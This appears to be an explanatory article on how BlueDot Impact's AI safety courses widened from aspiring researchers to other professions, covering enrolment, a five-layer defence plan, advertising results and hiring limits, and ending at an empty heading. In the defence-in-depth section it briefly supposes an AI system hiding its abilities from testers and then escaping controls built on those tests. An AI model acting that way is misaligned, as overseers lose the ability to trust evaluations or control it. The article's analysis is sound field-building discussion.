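# BlueDot Impact and the widening of AI safety courses from future researchers to other professionals

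## Who the courses were for, from 2021 to 2026

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit organisation that runs free online courses on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A small team in Cambridge, England, founded it in August 2022, and in 2026 it moved its headquarters to San Francisco. By the count in BlueDot Impact's *About us*, more than 10,000 people have taken its courses. (A Canadian company that tracks infectious diseases also uses the name BlueDot. The two are separate.)

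The first course, which is older than BlueDot, prepared people to do technical research. BlueDot later designed courses for policy staff, medical professionals, economists and founders of organisations, and in 2025 it released a short course for anyone. Throughout this period, it presented the longer courses as a way into a new job.

### The field and its vocabulary

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It includes technical research, policy and measures to protect society, such as better detection of new diseases in case someone uses AI to design one. AI alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. AI governance is the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that guide how people build and use AI. Course titles also use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do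 most intellectual work at about human level or above, and transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did.

Field-building means adding people, money and organisations to a field rather than doing its research. In AI safety it started from very little. The organisers of the first course compared the situation before 2021 to a physicist urging everyone to take up quantum physics when no university taught it. People who took the advice spent months or years reading blog posts in no particular order.

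In a cohort course, a small fixed group reads the same material and meets for guided discussion. In mid-2026 BlueDot Impact described its version as two or three hours of reading a week, followed by a two-hour live discussion among about eight people, led by an expert. The weekly meeting gives people a reason to finish the reading. BlueDot has put its average completion rate at about 75%, compared with about 20% for large open online courses. The format can't explain all of that difference, because BlueDot selects its participants and the open courses accept everyone.

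BlueDot Impact writes on the page for its *Technical AI Safety* course that it "runs a talent pipeline, not just a course". A recruitment pipeline is a sequence of courses, projects and fellowships that can lead to a full-time job in the field. Late in 2026, a programmer who knew nothing about AI safety could start with BlueDot's two-hour primer on how language models work, then take a 25-hour general course, a 30-hour technical course and a 30-hour project under a mentor. The programmer could then apply for competitive fellowships outside BlueDot, such as MATS, which trains new alignment researchers, and perhaps later join a safety team at an AI company. BlueDot staff look for promising people along the way and introduce them to hiring managers.

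General education helps people understand a subject as citizens or in their current work, with no expectation that they will change jobs. The same reading list could also serve a course meant to move people into new jobs, but the organiser would admit different people and hope they would do different things afterwards.

### A reading group that newcomers left

In 2020, Cambridge's only regular activity for people interested in AI safety was a reading group that discussed papers and blog posts. Jamie Bernardi, later a co-founder of BlueDot, ran it for a time. Nobody had settled whether members needed to know machine learning, the technique of training software on data instead of writing out its rules. Newcomers couldn't follow the discussion and didn't come back, and regulars got little from it because they kept explaining the same basic ideas to whoever had come that week. Bernardi concluded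 that an event meant for everyone serves nobody well, and that organisers should feel free to choose a particular audience.

In November 2020 Dewi Erwan discussed the problem with Richard Ngo. Erwan was an organiser at the Cambridge branch of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and Ngo was a PhD student at the university who worked on the foundations of alignment. Ngo offered to write a structured curriculum. Bernardi remembered the plan as a modest introductory course so that people could join the Cambridge group and keep up.

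The first people to take the course were ten leaders of AI safety groups around the world. They worked through Ngo's curriculum over seven weeks from January to March 2021, in two groups of five, one led by Ngo and the other by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. The organisers wanted to test the material and to train people who could lead later rounds.

The pandemic then pushed the next round online, and in late May 2021 Erwan opened applications worldwide. He expected about 50 applications, and the organisers' later counts of those received range from 230 to 268. They admitted 168 people and found 28 facilitators, most of them outside Britain. Participants met for an hour and a half a week over seven weeks and could then spend four more weeks on a project of their own. The 83 people who answered the closing survey were aged 16 to 41, with a median age of 24, and 82% were men. To address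 the earlier trouble with the reading group, the organisers grouped people by how much they already knew about machine learning and AI safety.

This was mainly a course for young technical people, but some applicants wanted to work on policy. The organisers put together a short governance curriculum to replace the last three weeks for their groups. Three of the 28 facilitators had a policy focus.

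Some people in the field doubted that a course was a good idea. They had taught themselves from papers and forum posts, and they suspected that anyone serious would do the same. They also saw little sense in teaching large numbers of people when graduates had few places to go next. Other critics feared that a course about AGI would inspire more people to build it than to make it safe. The organisers replied that self-taught newcomers wasted a great deal of time and might never find the most important work, and that the field would eventually need more people. They also pointed out that most applicants wanted to work on safety. The fear of inspiring people to build AGI became much less relevant after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, because AGI was already widely known.

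In October 2021, Ngo invited people to join a third round of the course, in groups of four to six (*AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, 2021). Anyone could apply, and he meant the curriculum to be accessible to people who had never studied machine learning, but expected it "to be most useful to people with technical backgrounds". One week covered governance, and a full governance course followed a few weeks later. Its announcement, *AI Governance Course*, described 11 weeks of readings, discussions and a project, taking two to four hours a week. The reason it gave for the course was that no other broad introduction also told people about careers.

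By January 2022 there were two tracks. The organisers offered the alignment track to people from mathematics and computer science who were considering technical safety research, and the governance track to people considering a career in policy. Both descriptions refer to work a person might go into, and offer little to someone who only wanted to be well informed.

### New subjects and new professions, 2022 to 2024

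Career change was also the founding purpose of BlueDot Impact, which Erwan, Bernardi and their colleagues set up so that they could concentrate on the courses. When it launched, BlueDot Impact said it aimed to increase the number of people working on some of the world's most pressing problems. It wanted to reach people who already had useful skills and wanted help with "the career-switching leap". The team had already run a course on alternative proteins (substitutes for meat and other animal products), so from the beginning it thought it could use the cohort format for different neglected subjects.

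The call for applications to the alignment course of February to April 2023 is the best early evidence of who the organisers thought would attend. BlueDot Impact was "most excited" about applicants in a strong position to do technical alignment research, such as professional software engineers and students of computer science, mathematics, physics or engineering. It expected 25–50% of participants to come from a variety of other backgrounds, and singled out community builders, who organise local groups and events. The course required around four hours a week for eight weeks, followed by a four-week project.

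That range means that even the technical course may have drawn up to half its participants from outside its main target group, which does not fit a simple account of a course for researchers later opening to everyone else. However, the range was a forecast rather than a headcount, and it does not cover what the other half did afterwards.

During 2023 BlueDot added subjects as well as people. In early summer it recruited for a governance course starting in July, and announced in the same call that it had renamed its website from "AGI Safety Fundamentals" to "AI Safety Fundamentals". By the end of the year it had redesigned the alignment course, written new governance material and run a pilot course on pandemics. In its review of the year, BlueDot Impact counted 100 professionals on the pilot from medicine, public health and synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms for new purposes).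 They already worked in professions that would have to deal with a pandemic, unlike the 24-year-olds of 2021.

In the same review, BlueDot said it was providing training materials on AI safety for policymakers in the UK. It also restated its aim, which was now a world in which "decision-makers are equipped" to make powerful technologies benefit everyone. This is closer to general education than anything in the founding announcement, because an official can be equipped without ever changing jobs.

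BlueDot changed how it ran the courses less than how it described them. It kept them part-time, at about five hours a week for two to three months, because it expected the most skilled and ambitious people to have demanding jobs already. At the end of each course it asked participants what they could do to contribute to the field, and it worked with recruiters at partner organisations. For 2024, its priority during the courses was to help "top students" find opportunities after they graduated.

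Post titles on BlueDot Impact's *Blog* suggest that in 2024 it also advertised to its audiences separately. Staff compared LinkedIn, Twitter and Reddit as places to reach technical people, and tried the programmers' site DEV. For the governance course, they bought ads on LinkedIn, Twitter and Politico, a political news outlet. BlueDot had the same kind of person in mind across these professions. *Am I the right fit for BlueDot's courses?* (2024) describes a suitable applicant as someone willing to take a leap, for instance by starting an organisation or changing career.

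BlueDot's first course not aimed at a particular profession came at the end of that year. BlueDot Impact's *Launching a 5-day Intro to Transformative AI course* invited applications for a course on 2–6 December 2024, at three hours a day. The course page, BlueDot Impact's *Intro to Transformative AI*, describes the audience as anyone who wants to understand transformative AI quickly, and promises them the knowledge and network to start contributing to AI safety. BlueDot had cut the time from around three months to a working week, and it accepted people as they applied. Each round had only 20 places, so this was not a course for the public, but it was a quicker way into the same field.

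### Economists, the public and AGI Strategy in 2025

BlueDot's narrowest course for a single profession was for economists, and it first ran in February 2025. BlueDot Impact's *Economics of Transformative AI* describes a nine-week course taking around five hours a week, with five weeks of reading and discussion in groups of about five people, then four weeks on a project. Applicants needed a background in economics from current work, research or graduate study, but no technical training. They could come from academia, government or industry.

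An economist could well take such a course and return to the same job with better-informed views. BlueDot allowed for this by including further independent study among its suggested next steps, alongside research projects, programmes and jobs. With a participant's permission, it would also make introductions to recruiters at what it called top organisations. A five-day version of the course was available for economists with less time. *Economics of Transformative AI Hackathon*, from Apart Research, a group that organises short research events, describes a weekend sprint held with BlueDot in April 2025, in which economists tried to turn the course's questions into research. BlueDot also shortened its governance course, and Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *AI Governance Fast-Track* advertised five intensive days on policy.

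BlueDot also launched The Future of AI in 2025. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *The Future of AI Course* announced it as a free, self-paced two-hour course that required no technical background. By December 2026 BlueDot had shortened it to 90 minutes. People can start without applying or waiting for a group. According to BlueDot Impact's *The Future of AI*, anyone who can use a web browser is eligible, and the course is meant for people who follow the news and wonder what AI will mean for daily life.

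The Future of AI is general education by the definition given above, and it is the only BlueDot course on AI's risks and prospects that clearly is. It also leads into BlueDot's other courses. In 2025, BlueDot Impact published a plan that divided its whole range of courses into three levels. The Future of AI was on the lowest, "Starter", which was open to everyone. Above it were four foundational courses, and above those were intensive programmes that specialists would design later. For a member of the public who finishes the 90-minute course and wants more, the next step is the recruitment pipeline.

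BlueDot aimed each of its four foundational courses at a different audience. AGI Strategy was for leaders and entrepreneurs, AI Governance for policymakers, Technical AI Safety for machine learning engineers, and Defensive Engineering for people who would build resilient infrastructure and emergency response systems. Elsewhere in the plan, it listed treaty negotiators, chip security experts, compliance auditors, crisis responders, economists and philosophers among the specialists the field needed. It listed so many because it thought society needs several independent layers of protection against dangerous AI, each of which a different profession has to build. BlueDot said it wanted "an entire defensive workforce, not a handful of AI safety researchers".

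This is the broadest description BlueDot has given of its audience. By using the word "workforce", it presents the philosophers and emergency planners on its list as future workers in AI safety.

### How many people enrolled

In the timeline on its *About us* page, BlueDot reports 400 participants in its first AI safety course for 2022, then 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and over 10,000 by 2026. The timeline has no figure for 2025.

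These numbers don't fit together very well. If 3,500 was the intake of 2024 alone, the running total at the end of that year was 4,800, close to the 5,000 or so that BlueDot gave in its 2025 plan. But when BlueDot merged its course websites into one, it wrote that it had grown to train 3,500 people across 110 countries, which reads like a total for all years. In December 2024 it was still inviting applicants to join a community of "2,000+". Its review of 2023 had already claimed over 2,000 graduates from the AI safety courses, although the figures of 400 and 900 add up to only 1,300.

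The later figures also vary. In April 2026, BlueDot Impact advertised more than 6,000 alumni on one course page. On 4 December 2026, BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* gave both "10,000+ alumni" and 12,000 people trained, a few paragraphs apart.

The inconsistencies in the figures look like the result of loose counting and outdated pages, and they are no reason to doubt that the courses grew. BlueDot taught a few hundred people in 2022 and, by its own figures, about 7,000 between its 2025 plan and the end of 2026. It doesn't split these totals by profession or course, so it is unclear how many of those people were economists, civil servants or nurses. The widening of the intended audience is well documented, but there is much less evidence about who actually took the courses.

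### Which courses still ran at the end of 2026

The table gives the main courses in the order in which they began. Where BlueDot changed the length of a course, both lengths appear.

| Course | First year | Intended audience | Length | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals (alignment) | 2021 | Mainly technical students and engineers | 7–8 weeks plus a project | Technical AI Safety covers the subject |
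| AI Governance, now Frontier AI Governance | 2022 | People considering policy careers; later also working professionals | 11–12 weeks; now 40 hours | Running |
| Pandemics, now Biosecurity | 2023 | Medical, public health and synthetic biology professionals; later also engineers, policy staff and entrepreneurs | 2–3 months part-time; now 30 hours | Running |
| Intro to Transformative AI | 2024 | Anyone able and keen to contribute to AI safety | 5 days, 15 hours | Missing from the 2026 lists |
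| Economics of Transformative AI | 2025 | Economists | 9 weeks, or 5 days | Material online; no sign of new groups |
| The Future of AI | 2025 | Everyone | 2 hours; now 90 minutes | Open, without application |
| AGI Strategy | 2025 | Leaders and entrepreneurs; later all backgrounds | 25 hours | Running |
| Technical AI Safety | By early 2026 | Researchers, engineers and people early in their careers | 30 hours | Running |

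In February 2026, Joshua Landes posted *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, a guide for people who wanted to use the material themselves. It lists four courses then running: AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety, Frontier AI Governance and Biosecurity. BlueDot's mid-2026 list has the same four, plus the project course for engineers and The Future of AI. Defensive Engineering, the fourth foundational course in the 2025 plan, is on neither list.

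Student societies, workplaces and groups of friends may run their own versions of the curricula without asking, as long as they credit BlueDot and don't pass the course off as BlueDot's. BlueDot estimated at the end of 2023 that over 100 local groups were doing so. Those groups choose their own members, so the material reaches people BlueDot never selected, and nobody seems to have counted these people.

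BlueDot recommends starting with AGI Strategy, the most open of its courses that require an application. In 2025 the course was meant for leaders and entrepreneurs. By December 2026 it was aimed at three groups: experts in fields such as policy, security or operations who want to redirect their skills, people moving into technical or governance roles, and newcomers who are "serious about making big moves". Recent participants had also included teachers, lawyers and community organisers. BlueDot doesn't ask for a particular CV but cares about what applicants will do next, and the first benefit it promises is a launchpad for a career in AI safety. Teachers may join, but it isn't clear that the course is meant for those who plan to keep teaching.

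BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* course is a partial exception. One of its three intended groups is professionals in policy, law, national security, economics, diplomacy or journalism who want to bring informed judgment about advanced AI to the work they already do. The other two are technical people exploring governance and people considering a next step such as a fellowship or a research career, and BlueDot points graduates towards its grants for changing careers "where relevant". It also discourages people who want training in corporate compliance or in rules for using AI at the office, which is probably what many employers would ask for first.

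The history of the course for economists has to be pieced together from several sources. It was not among the four courses that Landes counted in February 2026. In April BlueDot still had a page for it, with five units on today's AI systems, projected progress, automation, explosive growth and distribution, but the course is not on the mid-year list. The text of that list was probably some months old, because in July it still gave London as the headquarters and 5,000 as the number trained. In November the page for the short version, BlueDot Impact's *Economics of TAI Fast-Track*, was still online and still offered 20 places on each course to applicants on a rolling basis, in wording that seems to date from 2025. The same month Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Economics of Transformative AI (Multi week course)* described the longer course as reading and exercises that people do at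 their own pace. According to a note beneath that description, an AI system wrote it, so it is weak evidence on its own.

BlueDot had most likely stopped running discussion groups for economists by February 2026 and left the material up for anyone to read. Economists who want to study with others can still apply to Frontier AI Governance, which lists economics among several professions.

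## The case for recruiting from many professions

BlueDot Impact's argument for recruiting economists, founders and crisis planners alongside researchers starts from the speed of AI progress. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. BlueDot wrote in its 2025 plan that o3's results in coding, mathematics and general reasoning had surprised even experts, and that its courses "weren't comprehensive enough for what's coming".

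Staff then read the public literature on AI safety strategy and interviewed more than 50 people in the field. They asked how soon AI could pose major risks, how much it would cost to keep such systems under control, and how fast the most advanced abilities would spread to people who want to misuse them. They also asked whether AI would help attackers more than defenders, and how much evidence governments would need before acting. The experts disagreed about strategy. Those who worried most about misuse leaned towards central government control of AI training, while those who worried most about concentrated power preferred decentralised training and a society better able to absorb attacks.

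BlueDot concluded that the field should build several kinds of protection at once, because nobody knows which will work, and that this requires many kinds of people.

The reason to recruit widely is uncertainty about which protections will work, and that uncertainty would exist even if AI progress were slow. Fast progress is a reason to hurry, but it matters less to this argument than BlueDot's account suggests. BlueDot's interviews may support a broad plan, but none of the topics it listed was about staffing, so they don't show how many treaty negotiators or economists the field needs.

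### Five layers of protection

The plan is based on an engineering idea called defence in depth. A nuclear reactor has a containment vessel, backup cooling and control rods, so that if one fails the others still work. BlueDot sorted most work on AI safety into five layers of defence and named three occupations for each.

| Layer | Aim | Examples of measures | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stop rogue, hostile or unsafe groups from building unacceptably dangerous systems | Controls on computing power, domestic regulation, treaties | Treaty negotiators, chip security experts, policy designers |
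| Detect | Find out what systems can do before they cause harm | Tests of dangerous abilities, study of how models work inside (interpretability), audits | Interpretability researchers, capability evaluators, compliance auditors |
| Constrain | Keep systems under control even if they have dangerous abilities | Alignment and control techniques, defences against users who try to defeat a model's safeguards | Control engineers, alignment researchers, red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) |
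| Withstand | Make society resilient to AI-enabled threats | Stronger biosecurity and cybersecurity, crisis response | Biosecurity experts, cybersecurity specialists, crisis responders |
| Adapt | Manage social change and spread prosperity | Economic policy reform, new forms of governance, "redefining human purpose" | Economists, governance researchers, philosophers |

If each of five layers stopped only half of the threats that reached it, and the layers failed independently, one threat in 32 would get through all five. Even a layer this weak is worth building, because it halves whatever the others let through. BlueDot calls the layers independent, but they may not be. An AI system that hid its abilities from testers might also escape controls whose designers relied on those tests, so both layers would fail together.

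Only five of the fifteen occupations involve working directly on AI models, and all five belong to the "detect" and "constrain" layers. The 2021 course had mostly prepared people for work in those two layers.

BlueDot put economists in the last layer because, even if the other four succeed and AI becomes very capable without causing a catastrophe, it might still change who can earn a living and who holds power. Luke Drago, a former governance specialist at BlueDot, co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse* about that kind of economic transition. Whether economists belong in an AI safety plan depends on whether badly managed economic change counts as a serious harm from AI, and BlueDot thinks it does. Someone who counted only catastrophes would probably train economists last.

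Each foundational course served several of the five layers, because BlueDot considered governance necessary in every layer and technical safety necessary for at least detect and constrain. It left the design of the advanced courses to specialists it would hire later. Each specialist's role was to find out what was blocking progress in one area and recruit people who could fix it, then train them and place them in jobs.

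BlueDot carried out only part of this plan. At the end of 2026 it had no course specifically for chip security, cybersecurity or philosophy. People from those professions could take AGI Strategy, which gave everyone the same overview.

### Why founders were in the strategy course

BlueDot named entrepreneurs and leaders as the audience for AGI Strategy, although founders are not among the fifteen occupations. Its reasons are clearest in a late 2025 post about protective equipment for pandemics. BlueDot asked readers to imagine someone releasing ten pathogens, each about as contagious as COVID-19 and fatal to 20% of the people it infects. Governments order a lockdown, which lasts only as long as food, water and power reach people's homes. The workers who supply them will stay away if they think they will infect their families.

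BlueDot estimated that the United States had enough N95 masks to protect healthcare workers for 10 to 20 days, and no stockpile for critical workers in other industries. It proposed a large stockpile of reusable respirators, at a cost of $1–20 billion for North America. It knew of fewer than ten people working on the problem full-time.

Research could improve the respirators, but somebody also has to manufacture them cheaply, find a government or insurer to pay for them, and distribute them. BlueDot looked for serial entrepreneurs with experience in design, engineering and manufacturing, reasoning that past success is the best predictor of founding another successful company. It also wanted generalists who could join as early employees and experts who could act as advisers. By then, 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million had joined the AGI Strategy course, which ran alongside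 a small fund for new projects.

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, has made a similar argument. In July 2026 it advertised a salaried year for people who want to start something new, because there was "more important work to do than there are organizations to do it" (*Entrepreneur-in-Residence*, 2026). If that is right, the field needs people who can create new jobs, and a course that only prepares employees will leave some of its graduates competing for the same few.

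### From 2,000 people to 100,000

In the post about respirators, BlueDot also estimated that about 2,000 people were working full-time on AI safety, and wrote that this "needs to increase to 100,000 by 2030 to prevent worst-case scenarios".

That is fifty-fold growth in five years, which at a steady rate means multiplying by about 2.2 every year. The field would have about 4,400 people at the end of 2026, 9,600 a year later, 21,000 at the end of 2028 and 46,000 at the end of 2029. More than half of the total would join in the final year. Many of the new people would need employers that don't exist yet. If each new organisation employed 50 people, the field would need nearly 2,000 of them.

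Growth has so far been much slower. In an October 2026 interview on BlueDot Impact's blog, its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, said "something like two to three thousand people" were working full-time on making AI go well. That may be a slightly different group from the 2,000, and both figures are rough. But if the true number was 2,500, the field had grown by a quarter in about a year, when it needed to more than double to stay on target. To reach 100,000 by the end of 2030, it would have to grow about 2.5-fold every year. BlueDot had taught thousands of people, so a shortage of courses was probably not the main limit on growth.

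BlueDot did not explain where the 100,000 figure came from. About a year and a half earlier, in a June 2024 appeal to donors, it had written that steering powerful technologies would take contributions from "thousands of skilled individuals". At that time it had in mind "influential decision-makers" in government and industry, rather than the workforce it later described. It reasoned that governments pay too little to attract the best people and train their staff badly, while technology companies hire very able people but have strong reasons to cut corners.

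The 100,000 figure can be checked against BlueDot's 2025 plan, which calls for dozens of specialisations in each of five layers. If "dozens" means between 24 and 50, there are 120 to 250 specialisations, and 100,000 people would mean roughly 400 to 830 in each. That is plausible for cybersecurity but hard to believe for philosophy. A better method would be to estimate the staff each problem needs. BlueDot came close to this with respirators, where it counted the people already at work and priced the stockpile, but it did not say how many people the job would take.

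Without such an estimate, the target is good evidence of how ambitiously BlueDot thinks about its task, but weak evidence that the world needs fifty times as many people rather than five or ten times as many.

### Owners for problems

By 2026, BlueDot was talking more about particular problems. Erwan published its current strategy in September as *What we're building at BlueDot*, subtitled "The most important problems still need owners". On its website, BlueDot describes the strategy as making sure that the most important problems in AI safety and biosecurity have "capable owners". It advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve rather than from open jobs. Its mission, according to *About this blog*, is still to "build the workforce that protects humanity".

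Ransohoff's January 2026 essay, *There should be 'general managers' for more of the world's important problems*, gives a fuller idea of what an owner might be, although it isn't about BlueDot. She calls a problem orphaned if many people work on parts of it but nobody feels responsible for solving all of it. Her examples include preventing infection from every respiratory pathogen and halving the risk of human extinction. She wants each problem to have a leader who will use whatever means are needed to reach a defined outcome, and she contrasts this with field-building in general.

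BlueDot has applied the idea most fully to pandemics. In *Biosecurity Strategy*, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) divide pandemic defence into four layers (delay, detect, withstand and combat), supported by policy and field-building. They say the measures needed to reduce the risk exist but the teams to carry them out do not. BlueDot plans to publish "missions", well-defined projects or companies that someone could take on with funding from BlueDot and others. Scharfman and Strahle direct policy experts to policy and people who are good at recruiting to field-building. Builders and generalists can choose any layer that suits their interests or experience.

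This is a more convincing case for recruiting widely than the 2025 list of occupations, because it starts from work that somebody has described. It also changes who BlueDot needs. Under the 2025 plan, an economist was useful for knowing economics, but an owner has to be willing to take charge of a problem and able to raise money and recruit staff, which most people in any profession have never done.

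### Advertising to professionals

Recruiting from many professions depends on reaching people who don't already follow AI safety, which BlueDot Impact tried to do in 2024 with paid advertising. By then, its alignment course was no longer mainly for students. In a report on its June 2024 campaign, BlueDot described the typical participant as a working professional, usually one with several years' experience and a background in computing who lived in a rich English-speaking country.

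BlueDot first paid to advertise its governance course for the round that began in August 2024, with ads on LinkedIn, Twitter and Politico. According to BlueDot Impact's *Learnings from advertising on LinkedIn, Twitter & Politico (AI Governance)*, more than 1,100 people applied, and about 15% of those accepted came through the ads.

BlueDot compared its ad campaigns by cost per accepted applicant but did not publish the amounts. By that measure, the LinkedIn campaign did better than two of BlueDot's three earlier campaigns there. On Twitter, the cost per accepted applicant was about 11% lower than in the previous campaign. Politico did surprisingly badly, which BlueDot blamed on its own ads being cluttered, with text too small to read. Half of the Politico ads ran in a much larger format, and these got five times the click-through rate of the smaller ones and did 1.5 times as well as Politico's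 benchmark for that position. The test is therefore better evidence about small ads than about whether readers of political news care about AI governance.

A LinkedIn ad promoting the course certificate brought in the cheapest applications, but BlueDot rejected an unusually large share of them. It seems that many professionals will apply for a free credential, and they are a poorer fit for a course meant to get people to change careers. BlueDot decided to keep the ad and aim it at a better-chosen audience.

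BlueDot gave a price only for DEV, a site for programmers, where a campaign cost $1,000 and promised to show the ad 100,000 times. BlueDot Impact's *3 lessons we learned from launching ads on DEV* estimates that this would lead to 200 clicks, 8 people reaching the application form and 1.2 applications, or roughly $1,000 per application. That was more than the £550 (about $700 at the time) BlueDot then expected to spend teaching one student. BlueDot gave up on DEV at that price, and also gave up on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees.

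Applicants' answers about how they found a course can hide the effect of advertising. Jones (2024), in *What do applicants mean when they say they come from LinkedIn?*, found that at least 32% of the people who gave that answer had come through paid ads. But BlueDot did not report the professions of the people its governance ads brought in, or what they did after the course. The results show that BlueDot could find some suitable strangers at a bearable cost, but not whether they were the negotiators and auditors it had in mind.

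### Whether a course is the way to fill the roles

Even if a profession is useful to AI safety, the people in it may not need a course. A 25-hour course could help an experienced treaty negotiator understand which agreements about AI are worth seeking and whom to talk to, but it can't turn someone into a negotiator. A short course is therefore more likely to help people who already have the relevant skill than people who would have to learn it.

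Some professionals have used BlueDot's courses in this way. Milos Borenovic, who has a PhD in electrical engineering, stepped down as a chief executive to work on AI safety. In BlueDot Impact's *Quitting FinTech for AI Safety*, he credits its courses with getting him into the field. He is now chief product officer at Lucid Computing, which works on the hardware that runs advanced AI. His is a single case, told on BlueDot's own podcast, and he might have found another way in. AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course* describes a small local version, held over five Monday evenings from November 2026, that is partly for professionals from any field who wonder whether their experience could be useful.

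BlueDot recruited entrepreneurs for its respirator project by headhunting them rather than relying on a course. Its staff studied the problem for three weeks, interviewed more than 50 experts, and then approached entrepreneurs with a personal pitch about the threat, the funding and the experts they could meet. Erwan has also offered to mentor founders. In the stream described on MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)* page, participants choose one threat, work out which response best fits their skills, and finish with a strategy they can use to raise money and find a team.

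Other organisations pay experienced people to start working immediately. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory for people outside the usual hiring routes, lists a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and a six-week to six-month research placement at Anthropic for established technical leaders. These programmes are a more direct way to hire the people BlueDot's plan describes, but they cost far more per person than an online course, so they can't replace it at the scale BlueDot wants.

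Hiring may also be an obstacle. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that recruiters in the field often lack subject knowledge and have no clear idea of what makes a good candidate, so they avoid risks and favour people they already know. A course helps an economist or an engineer with this problem only through the introductions that come with it. BlueDot Impact seems to accept part of this objection. It wrote on a jobs site that "training alone isn't enough", and that it also helps people find roles or start organisations and gives grants for career changes.

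### Short forecasts and experienced recruits

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Tom Reed reported on the Effective Altruism Forum that Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, expects full superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in about two to three years.

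If they are right, this weakens the case for the target of 100,000 people by 2030 more than the case for the courses. On the steady path worked out above, fewer than a tenth of those people would be at work by the end of 2027, and almost four-fifths would join after 2028. A short course for someone who can act immediately would still be worth running, since it takes less than a working week. Training a beginner through a course, a project and a fellowship would be much harder to justify, because the beginner may only be ready when AI can already do the same research.

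This gives people with short forecasts a reason to prefer experienced recruits, and BlueDot has moved in that direction. In late 2025 it said it would focus its search for founders on serial entrepreneurs rather than junior people. In 2026 it also asked more than ten AI safety organisations about their hiring needs. They wanted "people who can hit the ground running", according to the title of its report, which is listed in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026).

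Irving's views also suggest a stronger objection, which applies to experienced recruits too. He thinks governments should slow the race towards superintelligence now, and that this depends on a few people: the heads of the AI companies, some national leaders and perhaps some people in China. If that decision matters most, a far larger workforce would have little effect on it, except where its members advise or pressure those people. Even so, the same article advertises jobs at Resolution, where Irving is hiring people to help align superintelligence.

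Fast AI progress could also strengthen the case for some less obvious professions. Scharfman and Strahle point out that the AI tools an attacker could use might improve at the speed of computing, while physical defences against biological threats don't. If AI soon takes over much of the research on models, the five occupations BlueDot listed for that work will need fewer new people, but somebody will still have to manufacture respirators and persuade governments to buy them. Those projects take years, so the people who can run them would need to start soon.

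## The case for admitting few people

Many people who hire for AI safety organisations think the field already has plenty of interested beginners but is short of experienced people who can lead work. They say most organisations have little room for anyone else. If they are right, a course that admits thousands of newcomers will mostly produce disappointed job applicants, and BlueDot would do better to teach a smaller number of people who are close to being useful.

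80,000 Hours advises people on careers that do good and runs a job board. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why every post on that board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants with elite credentials if the problems were so neglected. Conor Barnes, who manages the board, answered that applicants with excellent CVs often lack the skills or knowledge of the field that a job requires, and that a problem can need more people even when the organisations working on it don't have the managers to take them on.

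Another commenter compared this to a restaurant that advertises its jackfruit tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The commenter thought the restaurant could keep advertising as long as it mentioned the limit. The thread was about effective altruism jobs of all kinds, and people who had found work quickly had less reason to join it, so it is better evidence that some people were frustrated than of how many were.

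The numbers also support admitting few people. BlueDot Impact says it has more than 10,000 alumni. If the field employs 3,000 people and alumni held all of those jobs, at least seven in ten alumni would still work outside the field.

The next step after a BlueDot course is crowded too. About 20 research fellowships, in which people work under a mentor for a few months, expected to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. Erwan thought about that many people worked full-time in the whole field, so it would have to nearly double in a year to employ them all. They won't all want a job at once, though, because some do two fellowships and others go back to their degrees.

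### What employers told interviewers

BlueDot Impact talked to more than ten hiring managers, covering technical research, policy work and communications. The managers wanted people who could run a project on their own and cared deeply about the risks of AI. BlueDot combined their answers into imaginary candidates, such as a policy lead who has worked directly with government and knows how to get a memo to the right person. Few people have five years of experience in AI safety itself, so employers accept a strong record in another field. Most of these organisations have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries of technology companies, which is one reason they care so much about motivation.

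BlueDot did not publish its questions or how many managers gave each answer, and its post ends by recommending the AGI Strategy course. The recommendation partly fits what the managers said. If the ideal recruit is an accomplished outsider who lacks only background knowledge, the 25-hour course could help. It would do much less for a student with no track record.

John Teichman of MATS did a larger study in the last quarter of 2025 and published it on the Effective Altruism Forum. He interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work and less often about governance. He chose the organisations using MATS's knowledge of the field and described the result as a synthesis of impressions, so he reports reasons but not how many of the 23 agreed with each one.

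*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) is a newcomer's review of every post and document they could find, in late April 2026, on hiring and training in the field from about the previous three years. It also draws on five interviews with senior operations staff. It found that programmes produce many young researchers, but that senior researchers, experienced operations staff and people who decide on grants are all hard to find. It found almost no current public information about what governance organisations need.

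The review's author had been around AI safety for four months and warned that most of the material came from a few sources, above all MATS. The review also relies on BlueDot's interviews for its claim that senior researchers are scarce. The three works' agreement about that shortage is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because it rests on two small sets of interviews and a summary of them.

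Job advertisements provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. The *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers 69 roles open at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% of them, about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had an explicitly senior title. A job counted as open to beginners if its title included a word like "intern" or "junior", or if its description asked for no more than two years' experience. That rule would miss jobs that are open to beginners but not advertised that way, and eight organisations on one day is a small sample. But the rule would have to miss a lot of jobs for there to be enough openings for thousands of beginners.

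### How scarce mentors limit hiring

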